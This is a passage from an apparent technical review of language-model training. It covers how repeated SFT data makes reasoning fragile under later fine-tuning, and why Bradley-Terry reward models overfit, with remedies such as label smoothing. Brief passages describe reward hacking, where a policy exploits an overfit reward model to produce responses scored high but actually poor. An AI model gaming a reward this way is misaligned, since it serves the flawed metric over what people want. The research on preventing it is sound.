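| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | nearly the same for all checkpoints |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not reported |
| Entropy | not reported | not reported | 0.69 |

Validation loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning better than it predicts answer quality after SFT, perhaps because it penalizes the overconfidence that also limits reinforcement learning. It is only comparable between models tested on the same held-out examples, so Kang and colleagues did not use it to choose between datasets. Ding and colleagues used one validation set for all their datasets, whose solutions came from the same teacher, so they could compare losses across them. The lowest loss that a model reached during SFT had a correlation of −0.92 with its estimated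 ceiling across those datasets.

Pass@64 was the best predictor for choosing between datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. It did not separate the Qwen checkpoints, which all solved between 89.7% and 93.2% of problems within 64 attempts. Kang and colleagues compared models that differed in the amount of data as well as the number of epochs, so their pass@64 scores varied more. A model that solves a problem within 64 attempts can also fail every attempt in most groups of eight.

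Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, give a further reason not to rely on accuracy after SFT. They trained models to answer questions that combined memorized facts with facts in the prompt. Some models learned the two skills separately, and others trained on a small number of combined questions. The two groups had similar scores before reinforcement learning, which then nearly doubled the scores of the models that had learned the skills separately and added almost nothing for the others. The experiment varied the kind of SFT data, not the number of epochs.

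Entropy is the signal that takes the least compute to measure, since Aphale and Liu measured it only at the start of the response and didn't have to sample any answers. They propose treating a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18, and stopping reinforcement learning at step 150 if entropy has dropped by more than half since step 10. Stopping there would save 62.5% of a 400-step run. They set both limits using the Qwen runs, but the limits give some wrong results even on those runs. In the seed they used, the 3.8-epoch checkpoint passes both checks despite having the second-lowest peak, while the entropy check flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which did best in the larger test.

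Briefly running reinforcement learning from several checkpoints would measure the effect directly, but early progress can also be misleading. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, the model that finished with the highest reward would have looked like a poor choice in the first steps.

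## What happens when a model trained on repeated solutions is fine-tuned again

Reinforcement learning after SFT usually trains the same skill further. Many reasoning models also go through later fine-tuning unrelated to reasoning, such as when a company adapts a released model to its customers. Sheikh tested whether training on repeated texts makes a model's reasoning easier to damage at that stage.

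### Same problems, different texts

The experiments started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the test problems. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. These taught it almost no new mathematics, so later differences between the trained models must come from how the training presented the solutions. All three models received the same number of updates. The repeated-text model saw 579 solutions about eight times each, the single-pass model saw 4,480 solutions once each, and the fresh-solution model saw the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a new solution each time. All training used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters called an adapter.

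Each model was then trained on other data. The most realistic later stage was one epoch over 8,544 human-written instructions with answers, at the learning rate used for the reasoning training. Two stress tests used 20 updates at three times that rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used puzzles about short programs with only the answer as the target, which trains the model to answer without reasoning.

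Sheikh tested the models on 221 of the harder problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and sampled four answers to each. Every response began with the marker that opens the reasoning, so that a model could not simply skip the reasoning.

| Model | After reasoning training | After one epoch of instructions | After instruction stress test | After bare-answer stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
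| Base model, no reasoning training | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Repeated-text | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Single-pass | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The three trained models were equally accurate at first, but only the repeated-text model got worse when fine-tuned again. The damage came from repeating the same texts and not from a shortage of problems, since the fresh-solution model had trained on just as few. On 59 harder AIME problems, the instruction stress test lowered the repeated-text model's accuracy from 69.9% to 22.0%, while the single-pass model's stayed at around 70%.

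Since s1 and LIMO train repeatedly on traces from stronger models, Sheikh also ran the experiment with traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The repeated-text model's score fell further than before, from 95.0% to 33.7% in the instruction stress test and to 1.1% in the bare-answer test. The other two models stayed above 94%.

### How many passes, and how harsh a later stage

Checkpoints of the repeated-text model saved after about one and three passes lost less than three points in either stress test, so the damage began between three and eight passes. Two other models showed damage after only three passes. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 96.3% to 79.6% in the bare-answer test, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano fell from 95.6% to 69.8% in the instruction test. Nemotron's single-pass version also lost 12 points in that test, so repetition explains only part of the drop.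 A number of passes that is safe for one model may be too many for another.

The learning rate of the later stage affected the damage more than the length of that stage did. The table shows how many more points the repeated-text model lost than the single-pass model during instruction tuning.

| Learning rate of the later stage | 20 updates | 60 updates | 267 updates (one epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|
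| Same as in reasoning training | 12.6 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Three times as high | 36.2 | 55.2 | not tested |

Sixty updates at the lower learning rate did about a third of the damage that 20 did at the higher rate, even though the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was the same. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) describes similar results by Lin and colleagues, in which smaller learning rates preserved more of a model's general abilities with comparable performance on the new task. Someone adapting a model with an unknown training history could therefore start with a low rate, but Sheikh still found a loss of about ten points at the lowest rate tested.

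### Suppressed rather than erased

After the bare-answer test, the repeated-text model's median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the single-pass model. Nearly all of the repeated-text model's responses ended before it had closed its reasoning. Sheikh tried a version of budget forcing, adding "Wait" up to eight times when a response ended too early or without a final answer. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction test, but only 6.5% after the bare-answer test.

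A little more training worked much better. Sheikh trained the damaged models on correct solutions to new problems, again in batches of 32.

| Repeated texts | Later stage | Before retraining | After 1 update | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions | instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 93.9% |
| Own solutions | bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b traces | instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 93.1% |
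| gpt-oss-120b traces | bare answers | 1.1% | 21.6% | 91.5% |

Five updates use only 160 examples, far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. To check that the new solutions weren't reteaching mathematics, Sheikh retrained two of the damaged models on the base model's reasoned answers to chat prompts that contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates brought them back to 94.0% and 92.3%. The models had evidently kept their mathematical ability but stopped carrying their reasoning through to the end.

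The quick recovery doesn't help a user who fine-tunes such a model and stops there. Ordinary testing can also hide the problem. When Sheikh let the models answer freely after the instruction stress test, none of the 9-billion-parameter models opened its reasoning, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The gap between the repeated-text and single-pass models was only 9.7 points, compared with 35.4 when Sheikh opened the reasoning for them. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary answers without traces can make a model lose its explicit reasoning while its final answers remain plausible. A developer therefore has to test a fine-tuned model both with and without opening its reasoning for it, to tell whether the model has only stopped opening its reasoning or has also become worse at reasoning.

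### Why confidence alone does not explain it

Repetition lowers entropy, so overconfidence is an obvious suspect. Sheikh measured a related quantity, the amount by which training had lowered the probability of solutions written by the base model:

$$B = \text{average over tokens of } \left[\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{trained}}\right]$$

$B$ was 0.111 for the repeated-text model and 0.0004 for the single-pass and fresh-solution models. The repeated-text model made each token about 10% less probable on average. Most of the change (63%) came from positions where the base model's most probable token remained the most probable in the repeated-text model and its probability increased.

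Sheikh then trained a fourth model to be confident without repeating any texts. It made a single pass over solutions sampled at a lower temperature, which favors probable tokens. Its $B$ rose to 0.082, about three quarters of the repeated-text model's 0.111, but it scored 95.0% and 92.4% after the two stress tests, compared with 93.1% before them. High confidence alone therefore does not make a model fragile, unless the damage begins at some $B$ between 0.082 and 0.111.

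Scores could also fall when $B$ was low. In an exploratory experiment on arithmetic puzzles, Sheikh mixed new samples from the starting model into the repeated training. This kept $B$ at 0.0085, but the model's score on the bare-answer test still fell from 75.3% to 48.2%.

The remaining difference is that the repeated-text model fits a few hundred texts more closely. Its token accuracy on them, the share of tokens it ranked as most probable, was still only 90.7%, compared with 85.1% for the base model. The best long-CoT models of Kopiczko and colleagues reached about 96% or higher. If a close fit causes the fragility, those models could be even more fragile, but Sheikh did not test any models that had memorized their data so thoroughly.

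Repetition might also make the parameters more sensitive to change, so that any later update does more harm. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models became more sensitive in this way after longer pretraining. On the arithmetic puzzles, one update of training on bare answers raised the loss on the next batch from 11.8 to 26.9 and from 10.4 to 19.5 in two models trained on repeated text. The loss fell in models that had seen each text about once. Instruction tuning caused no such jump but still lowered accuracy, so sensitivity explains at most part of the harm.

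### Fresh solutions and replay

Using a new correct solution each time a problem was repeated prevented the damage in every later stage where Sheikh tried it on mathematics. This method requires no additional problems, but it does require about eight correct solutions per problem. The base model could produce these within 24 attempts per problem for 577 of the 579 problems. Problems that the model rarely solves would need many more attempts or a stronger teacher model.

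The second remedy, replay, mixes some of the earlier training data into the later stage. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch, or 6.25%, with texts from the model's reasoning training. Over 60 updates of instruction tuning at the lower learning rate, the repeated-text model's extra loss shrank from 13.1 points to 1.1. With the gpt-oss-120b traces, it went from 6.9 points to slightly below zero. The model had already seen the replayed texts about eight times, so further repetition is harmless, or even useful, alongside the new data. Sheikh did not try replay in the stress tests. Replay also requires the original data, which a developer planning several training stages has but an outside user often does not.

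### How far the results reach

The effect had the same direction in every run, but its size varied. Across four different sets of 579 repeated solutions, the extra loss in the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Three runs at the lower learning rate varied much less, with extra losses of 13.1 to 17.8 points. The stress test was also extreme for the 35-billion-parameter model: even its base version, which had no reasoning training, fell from 96.0% to 48.1%.

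All these results come from LoRA training in which the later stage continued training the same adapter. Larger adapters did not reduce the damage, but full fine-tuning could behave differently. The original weights stayed frozen throughout, which may have made the lost ability easier to recover.

The base model could solve nearly all of the test problems, so the experiments mostly concern a skill it already had. To test a new skill, Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model could do only 0.2% of the time.

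| Model | After training | After 60 updates of instruction tuning | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated-text | 37.9% | 26.6% | 11.3 |
| Single-pass | 66.3% | 50.8% | 15.5 |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 19.4 |

Here repetition hurt mainly because the model learned less in the first place. All three models then lost part of the skill, and the fresh-solution model lost the most. The single-pass model's lead reverses the long-CoT result, perhaps because these solutions averaged only 871 tokens.

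Sheikh is the study's only author, but registered 70 predictions before running the experiments, which makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation afterwards. Seventeen failed at least in part, 12 of them on the arithmetic puzzles, and three could not be judged. The predictions behind the main results held. One failed prediction was that the model trained on repeated gpt-oss-120b traces would lose at least ten points more than its single-pass counterpart after 60 updates on instruction data at the lower learning rate; the difference was 6.9 points.

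### Evidence from other kinds of training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, agree that a test right after training can miss fragility. They trained small models in three stages and mixed some of the second stage's data into the first. This barely changed the loss right after the second stage, but the models forgot less in the third. They did not test heavy repetition, but Kang and colleagues did. They found that models given eight epochs of SFT scored better than models given two before reinforcement learning, but worse after it, although the reinforcement learning trained the same skill as the SFT.

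When models learn facts, repeating identical text also has a different effect from paraphrasing it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), identical text helped for about 20 exposures and then sharply worsened results, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. The difference nearly disappeared at a batch size of 256, probably because larger batches contained more general text. This is consistent with the success of replay, which also mixes other material into training, but the experiment had no later fine-tuning stage.

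However, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that methods for deliberately removing facts worked better when the model had learned the facts from several paraphrases instead of one description. But these methods target the facts directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damages earlier knowledge as a side effect.

The closest test with facts indicates that the later data causes the forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B an invented fact and then ten more, one at a time. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two formats or by training on 24 varied examples. The table gives accuracy on questions about the first fact after the model had learned the other ten.

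| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Repeating data in the later training did great harm, but repeating the first fact made no clear difference. This only partly conflicts with Sheikh's result, because Sheikh's later stages showed each example once. Repeated data could both damage what a model already knows and leave a newly trained reasoning habit fragile. A single invented fact may also be too different from hundreds of reasoning traces for the same rule to apply to both.

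The two studies have more similar findings on what forgetting involves. After teaching models 20 facts, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model taught with repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact.

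## Why reward models overfit when they see comparisons again

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs but its reward model for only one, because further epochs quickly made it overfit. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, even a single epoch made the reward model overfit.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one score instead of next-token probabilities. Developers train it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by pairwise comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model converts the scores of two responses into the probability that a judge prefers A to B:

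$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. The training loss, which Lambert derives from this formula, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

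Suppose a pair has a single label, and 73% of all judges would agree with it. That share corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.

| Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss on the training label | Average loss on other judges' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.351 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 2.689 |

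The training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, but it never reaches zero. The loss on other judges' labels is lowest at the true gap of 1, and at a gap of 5 it is almost twice as high as at a gap of zero. The model scores the same response higher at every gap above zero, so its accuracy on this pair stays the same as the gap grows past 1 and the validation loss rises.

More labels for the same pair limit the gap only if some of them disagree. If seven of ten judges choose A, the best-fitting gap is log(7/3), or 0.85. If all ten choose A, no finite gap fits best. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another in five straight games. The best-fitting probability of winning is exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap, even though five games are too few to conclude that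 the other player can never win.

Glickman also restates Ford's 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if every group of competitors has both beaten and lost to competitors outside the group. Preference datasets don't meet this condition, because annotators compare a response only with others to the same prompt, and the response that an annotator ranks first has never lost.

However, a reward model computes all scores with the same parameters instead of storing a separate score for each response, so widening the gap in one pair also changes the scores of similar responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory therefore doesn't apply directly. Conflicting labels on similar responses can limit the gaps, much as disagreement about a single pair would. This effect probably weakens over repeated epochs,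 as the model learns to recognize individual responses and score them separately.

The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses already widens during the first epoch. The loss pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, which is 0.5 at a gap of zero and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, so the push weakens as the gap grows but never stops. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed models through one epoch of training. The overall size of the final layer's weights stayed about the same, while the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected responses moved steadily further apart.

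Widening gaps may also explain which pairs a reward model memorizes. Verhoeven and colleagues found the most memorization in pairs where users strongly preferred one response, although those should be the easiest to judge by general rules. They suggest that the model can safely lower its loss on such pairs by widening the gap. An ideal reward model would save memorization for close calls. In one of their two datasets, the loss function included a term that favored wider gaps on strong preferences, which could have produced the pattern. But the result was similar on the other dataset, where the loss had no such term.

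### One noisy bit per pair

A preference label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, and usually less because annotators disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, a single label would match the majority view about 84% of the time and provide roughly a third of a bit of information about it.

In SFT, by contrast, every token of a demonstration is a target. After one pass over 51,200 traces, Kopiczko and colleagues' Olmo model still got about a quarter of its training tokens wrong. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, that leaves about 1,200 that the model could still learn from in a second pass. A preference pair may also contain hundreds of tokens, but the reward model uses them only as input to predict one label.

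The label contains little information and the responses contain a lot of text, so many differences between the responses could explain the annotator's choice, including length, tone, formatting and accuracy. The loss is the same whichever difference the reward model uses. Verhoeven and colleagues found that, in a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the best predictor of how strongly the reward model memorized a pair was which language models had written the responses. Their reward models also favored longer responses on unseen pairs, and had to memorize the pairs where people preferred the shorter one.

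The SFT loss also keeps falling as a model grows more confident, because a token's probability can approach 1 without reaching it, so unlimited confidence can't fully explain why reward models overfit. Kopiczko and colleagues' most accurate models had rising validation loss, but they were judged by the answers they wrote, whereas a reward model is used only for its scores. If it gives a bad response a very high score, the policy learns to produce more responses like it.

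### Repetition within a single epoch

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and each response appears in $K-1$ of them.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Appearances of each response | Maximum information in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.6 bits |
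| 6 | 15 | 5 | 9.5 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 18.5 bits |

The labels also repeat information. If A ranks above B and B above C, the label for A and C adds nothing. Nine responses form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so the 36 labels from one ranking carry at most 18.5 bits, about half as many as 36 independent labels could.

Ouyang and colleagues at first treated every pair of responses as a separate training example and shuffled all the pairs together. The model could then train on the same response in up to eight updates in a single pass. They attribute the overfitting to this repetition. By the eighth update on a response, the model had already adjusted its parameters to that text seven times, much as it would have by the eighth epoch over a dataset in which every response appeared once.

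Their solution was to keep all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch and average the loss over them:

$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The model scores each response once, uses that score in all of the response's pairs, and then makes a single update based on the whole ranking. Suppose nine responses start with equal scores. The top response has eight wins and no losses, so its score gets a push proportional to 8. The next has seven wins and one loss, for a push of 6, and so on down to −8 for the last. The middle response has four wins and four losses, so its score gets no push.

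Grouping also saves compute, because the model processes each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in. With 64 prompts per batch, an update could cover up to 2,304 comparisons, and one epoch over 33,000 prompts took about 516 updates. Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss with grouping, but give no figures. Grouping also changed the size and number of updates, which may explain some of the improvement. Even with grouping, a second epoch could still cause overfitting.

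Other datasets repeat responses less evenly. In Verhoeven and colleagues' dataset with four responses per turn, people picked the best response without ranking the rest. The best response is the chosen one in all three of the turn's pairs, while each of the others appears only once, as the rejected one.

### How one comparison can outweigh a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a simple example to show how overfitting to a rare comparison can mislead reinforcement learning. Three possible responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 2 but only one between responses 1 and 3.

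By the Bradley-Terry formula, option 1 should win 73% of the time against either of the others. Over 1,000 comparisons with option 2, it wins about 731 times, and the best-fitting gap is very close to the true gap of 1. Its single comparison with option 3 has two possible results:

- With probability 0.73, option 1 wins, and the best-fitting score puts it infinitely far above option 3.
- With probability 0.27, option 3 wins, and the best-fitting score puts it infinitely far above option 1.

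In the unlucky case, a policy that maximizes the learned reward will always choose option 3, whose true reward is zero. The thousand other comparisons can't prevent this because none of them involve option 3. The danger grows with the number of rarely compared options. If option 1 were compared once with each of ten such options, at least one of them would beat it with a probability of about 96%.

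Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which the fully fitted model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. This is consistent with the standard result that the best-fitting scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, because that result assumes that each pair's share of comparisons stays fixed, so even rare pairs eventually get many labels. In the constructed problem, the rare pair's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so its expected number of comparisons stays at one.

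Early stopping helps in this example. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start out equal, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives

$$r(a) - r(b) = \alpha \left[(\text{wins}_a - \text{losses}_a) - (\text{wins}_b - \text{losses}_b)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Each score depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. In the unlucky case, with typical results for the common pair, the counts are:

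| Option | Wins | Losses | Net wins | Rank after one step | Rank when fully fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 269 | 731 | −462 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After one step, option 1 has by far the highest reward, even though it lost its only comparison with option 3. With further training, the gap between options 1 and 2 soon settles near its correct value. The single comparison has a thousandth as much weight in the loss, so option 3's reward rises slowly, but no other label lowers it, and it eventually exceeds option 1's.

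The theorem covers only one gradient step, and an epoch usually takes hundreds. Net wins are also a crude measure of quality. An option that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, so it would rank above one that wins 90 of 100, which has 80. In a real preference dataset, almost every response is as rare as option 3, so the argument depends on the reward model treating similar responses as the same option.

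### Iterative Data Smoothing

Stopping after one epoch leaves the reward model partly untrained. Zhu and colleagues instead propose changing the labels between epochs, in a method they call Iterative Data Smoothing. Each label $y$ starts at 1 if the annotator preferred response A and at 0 if the annotator preferred B. The first epoch is ordinary training. After each epoch, the algorithm moves every label toward the model's current prediction:

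$$y_{\text{new}} = (1 - \beta)\, y_{\text{old}} + \beta\, p(A \succ B)$$

The next epoch uses the new labels in a loss that allows values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss} = -y \log p(A \succ B) - (1 - y) \log p(B \succ A)$$

For a label strictly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting gap is finite and equals $\log(y/(1-y))$.

In the unlucky case above, suppose the first epoch leaves option 1 with a score 0.46 higher than option 3. The model then gives option 3 a 39% chance of winning. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the label in option 3's favor drops from 1 to 0.57. If the gap stays about the same, the next adjustment lowers the label to 0.44. The scores that best fit this label put option 3 about 0.24 below option 1, so the mistaken comparison can no longer make option 3 rank first.

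Zhu and colleagues explain the method by comparing how fast the scores and the labels change. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores change faster and get close to the truth before the labels have moved much. For a pair with few comparisons, the labels move toward one half first, so the score gap stays small and the model's confidence stays low.

They first tested the method on simulated problems like the three-option example, but with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfit, while with smoothed labels the loss on new comparisons kept falling. A policy optimized against the smoothed reward also reached the best possible true reward. They ran this test with only one random seed and had built the problem to make ordinary training fail.

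The language-model experiments used prompts and responses from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, from which new labels were sampled. Smaller reward models, with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothed labels their test loss kept falling until it leveled off.

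Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries, ordinary training lost little accuracy, but the policies trained against the two reward models still differed clearly in true reward.

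The loss may have fallen smoothly partly because, at the end of each epoch, Zhu and colleagues restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They did this because badly adjusted labels could damage the model. This is less of a concern for the reinforcement learning results, because the team chose the best checkpoint for both methods.

A larger problem with the theory is that if the algorithm runs long enough, every label reaches one half and all scores become equal, so it still has to stop at the right time. The guarantee for common pairs also requires $\beta$ times the number of epochs to be far below 1, but the language-model experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.7. Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that gives less weight to uncertain pairs instead of changing their labels. In theory this version can settle on the true rewards, but in preliminary tests it did worse and overfit.

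The researchers designed their labels to contain only random errors, and they acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overfitting. This kind of label smoothing could make bias worse. If a reward model has learned to favor long responses, the algorithm will gradually weaken the correct labels of people who preferred a short one.

### Soft labels from annotators

Labels between 0 and 1, called soft labels, can also come directly from people. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then kept only the comparisons with the two strongest ratings and treated those ratings as equivalent. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead converts such ratings to numbers. On a five-level scale, "slightly better" is 0.75, and the guidelines tell annotators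 that it means 75% of people would prefer the response. The reward gap that best fits that label is 1.1.

Finer scales reduce noise if the labels are right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With two options, one annotator in five will label the pair the wrong way. If ties are allowed, annotators could call it a tie 40% of the time and choose A 60% of the time, which gives the same average without any reversed labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit random noise. In their experiments, finer scales improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some tied pairs also helped.

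Label smoothing needs no additional judgments. It treats every label as if it had a small fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. *GRAM* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) + \varepsilon\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the best gap for every pair is 2.2. *GRAM* describes label smoothing as critical for training its reward models, although smoothing had often been of little use for language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports more mixed results. Smoothing raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.1 to 65.8 for one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 67.5 to 74.7 for a newer one. On two other tests, the older model did slightly worse with smoothing.

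A finite gap between two options' scores can still rank them in the wrong order. One of Glickman's remedies adds a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss to each side of every pair. If the fraction is one half, a single observed win implies a 75% chance of winning again, while 731 wins in 1,000 still imply about 73%. In the unlucky three-option case, option 3 would still rank above option 1, but by about 0.4 instead of infinity.

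Ridge regularization, which Glickman uses as a baseline, subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. This can correct the order, because option 3 has only one win to offset the penalty on a high score. A $\lambda$ above roughly 0.75 keeps option 1 first. With a very strong penalty, the scores become proportional to net wins, as they are after a single gradient step.

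### Penalties that leave the gap free

Some common additions to the loss may make training more stable but don't limit the gap between a pair's scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) introduced a centering loss, which penalizes the squared sum of a pair's scores, so that they could combine several reward models by taking, for example, the median score. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all scores for a prompt, so each model's scores could be offset by a different amount, which would make the median meaningless. Centering removes these offsets, but scores of 10 and −10 add up to zero and incur no penalty. Verhoeven and colleagues used a centering loss, and their reward models still had their best validation results after one epoch.

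*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) combines centering with a penalty for moving the model's parameters away from reference values, and this penalty does limit the gap indirectly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) changes the training objective so that the best predicted probability is always below 1.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies a pair's loss by the strength of the annotator's preference. A pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect on an update as three copies of it in the batch. The reasoning is that slight preferences are more often annotation errors, so the extra weight goes to more reliable labels. Even with this weighting, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows.

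Hong and colleagues penalize the square of the average score in a batch. This penalty is also zero when high and low scores cancel out, yet it made the reward models' internal representations more uniform in size. It also improved their judgments on unseen prompts and on responses from unseen models. The penalty did better than a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair's scores apart once the gap reaches a set margin, so capping the gap may not be the best remedy. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained against these models wrote 40% shorter responses and had a 7% higher win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

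Another approach is to train reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) does this and finds that it makes them more robust to paraphrasing and to other changes that they had not seen in training. Repeated comparisons make it easier for a reward model to learn to recognize the exact wording of a response, and a model that must score paraphrases alike can't rely on this as much.

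## Evidence for and against the one-epoch rule for reward models

Many developers train reward models for a single epoch, and some take it as established that more epochs cause overfitting. Few groups have published measurements, and their results conflict on whether a second epoch is harmful.

### Reports of a second epoch failing

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses, gives the strongest warning against repeating data. Cohere found that its reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed on a second epoch. It therefore trained in two stages on different data. The first stage was one epoch over about 4 million lower-quality samples, which a group of other reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with much smaller batches and a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $4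 \times 10^{-5}$.

Cohere gives no figures for the collapse and does not say at which learning rate it happened. Its final recipe uses soft labels, including 0.999 for the most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties. A reward gap of 6.9 best fits a label of 0.999, so the loss does not keep pushing any pair's scores apart indefinitely. If Cohere was already using these labels when performance collapsed, limiting the gap was not enough to prevent it.

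*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder result from a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Its developers tried longer schedules at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and found that one epoch worked best, again without giving figures.

Other recipes rely on earlier work. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". It cites two papers for this, including the one on Iterative Data Smoothing, in which small reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs. *RLBFF* trains its generative reward models, which write text before giving a verdict, for three epochs. These models learn from text they sample during training, so a later epoch repeats the questions but not the text.

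### What the overfitted models had memorized

Verhoeven and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements supporting the rule. They trained Llama-3.2-1B reward models on two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. Between the first and third epochs, accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

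The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss also measures how well it judges unseen pairs. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every pair. If it had learned only general rules, it would judge seen and unseen pairs about equally well, and the loss would continue smoothly. The sudden drop suggests that the model memorized something about individual pairs in a single pass. The drops continued in five runs that Verhoeven and colleagues extended to ten epochs.

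To find out which pairs the models memorized, they took the average probability that the 20 models trained on a pair gave to the human's choice and subtracted the average for the five models not trained on it. If these averages were 0.95 and 0.40, for example, the pair's memorization score would be 0.55.

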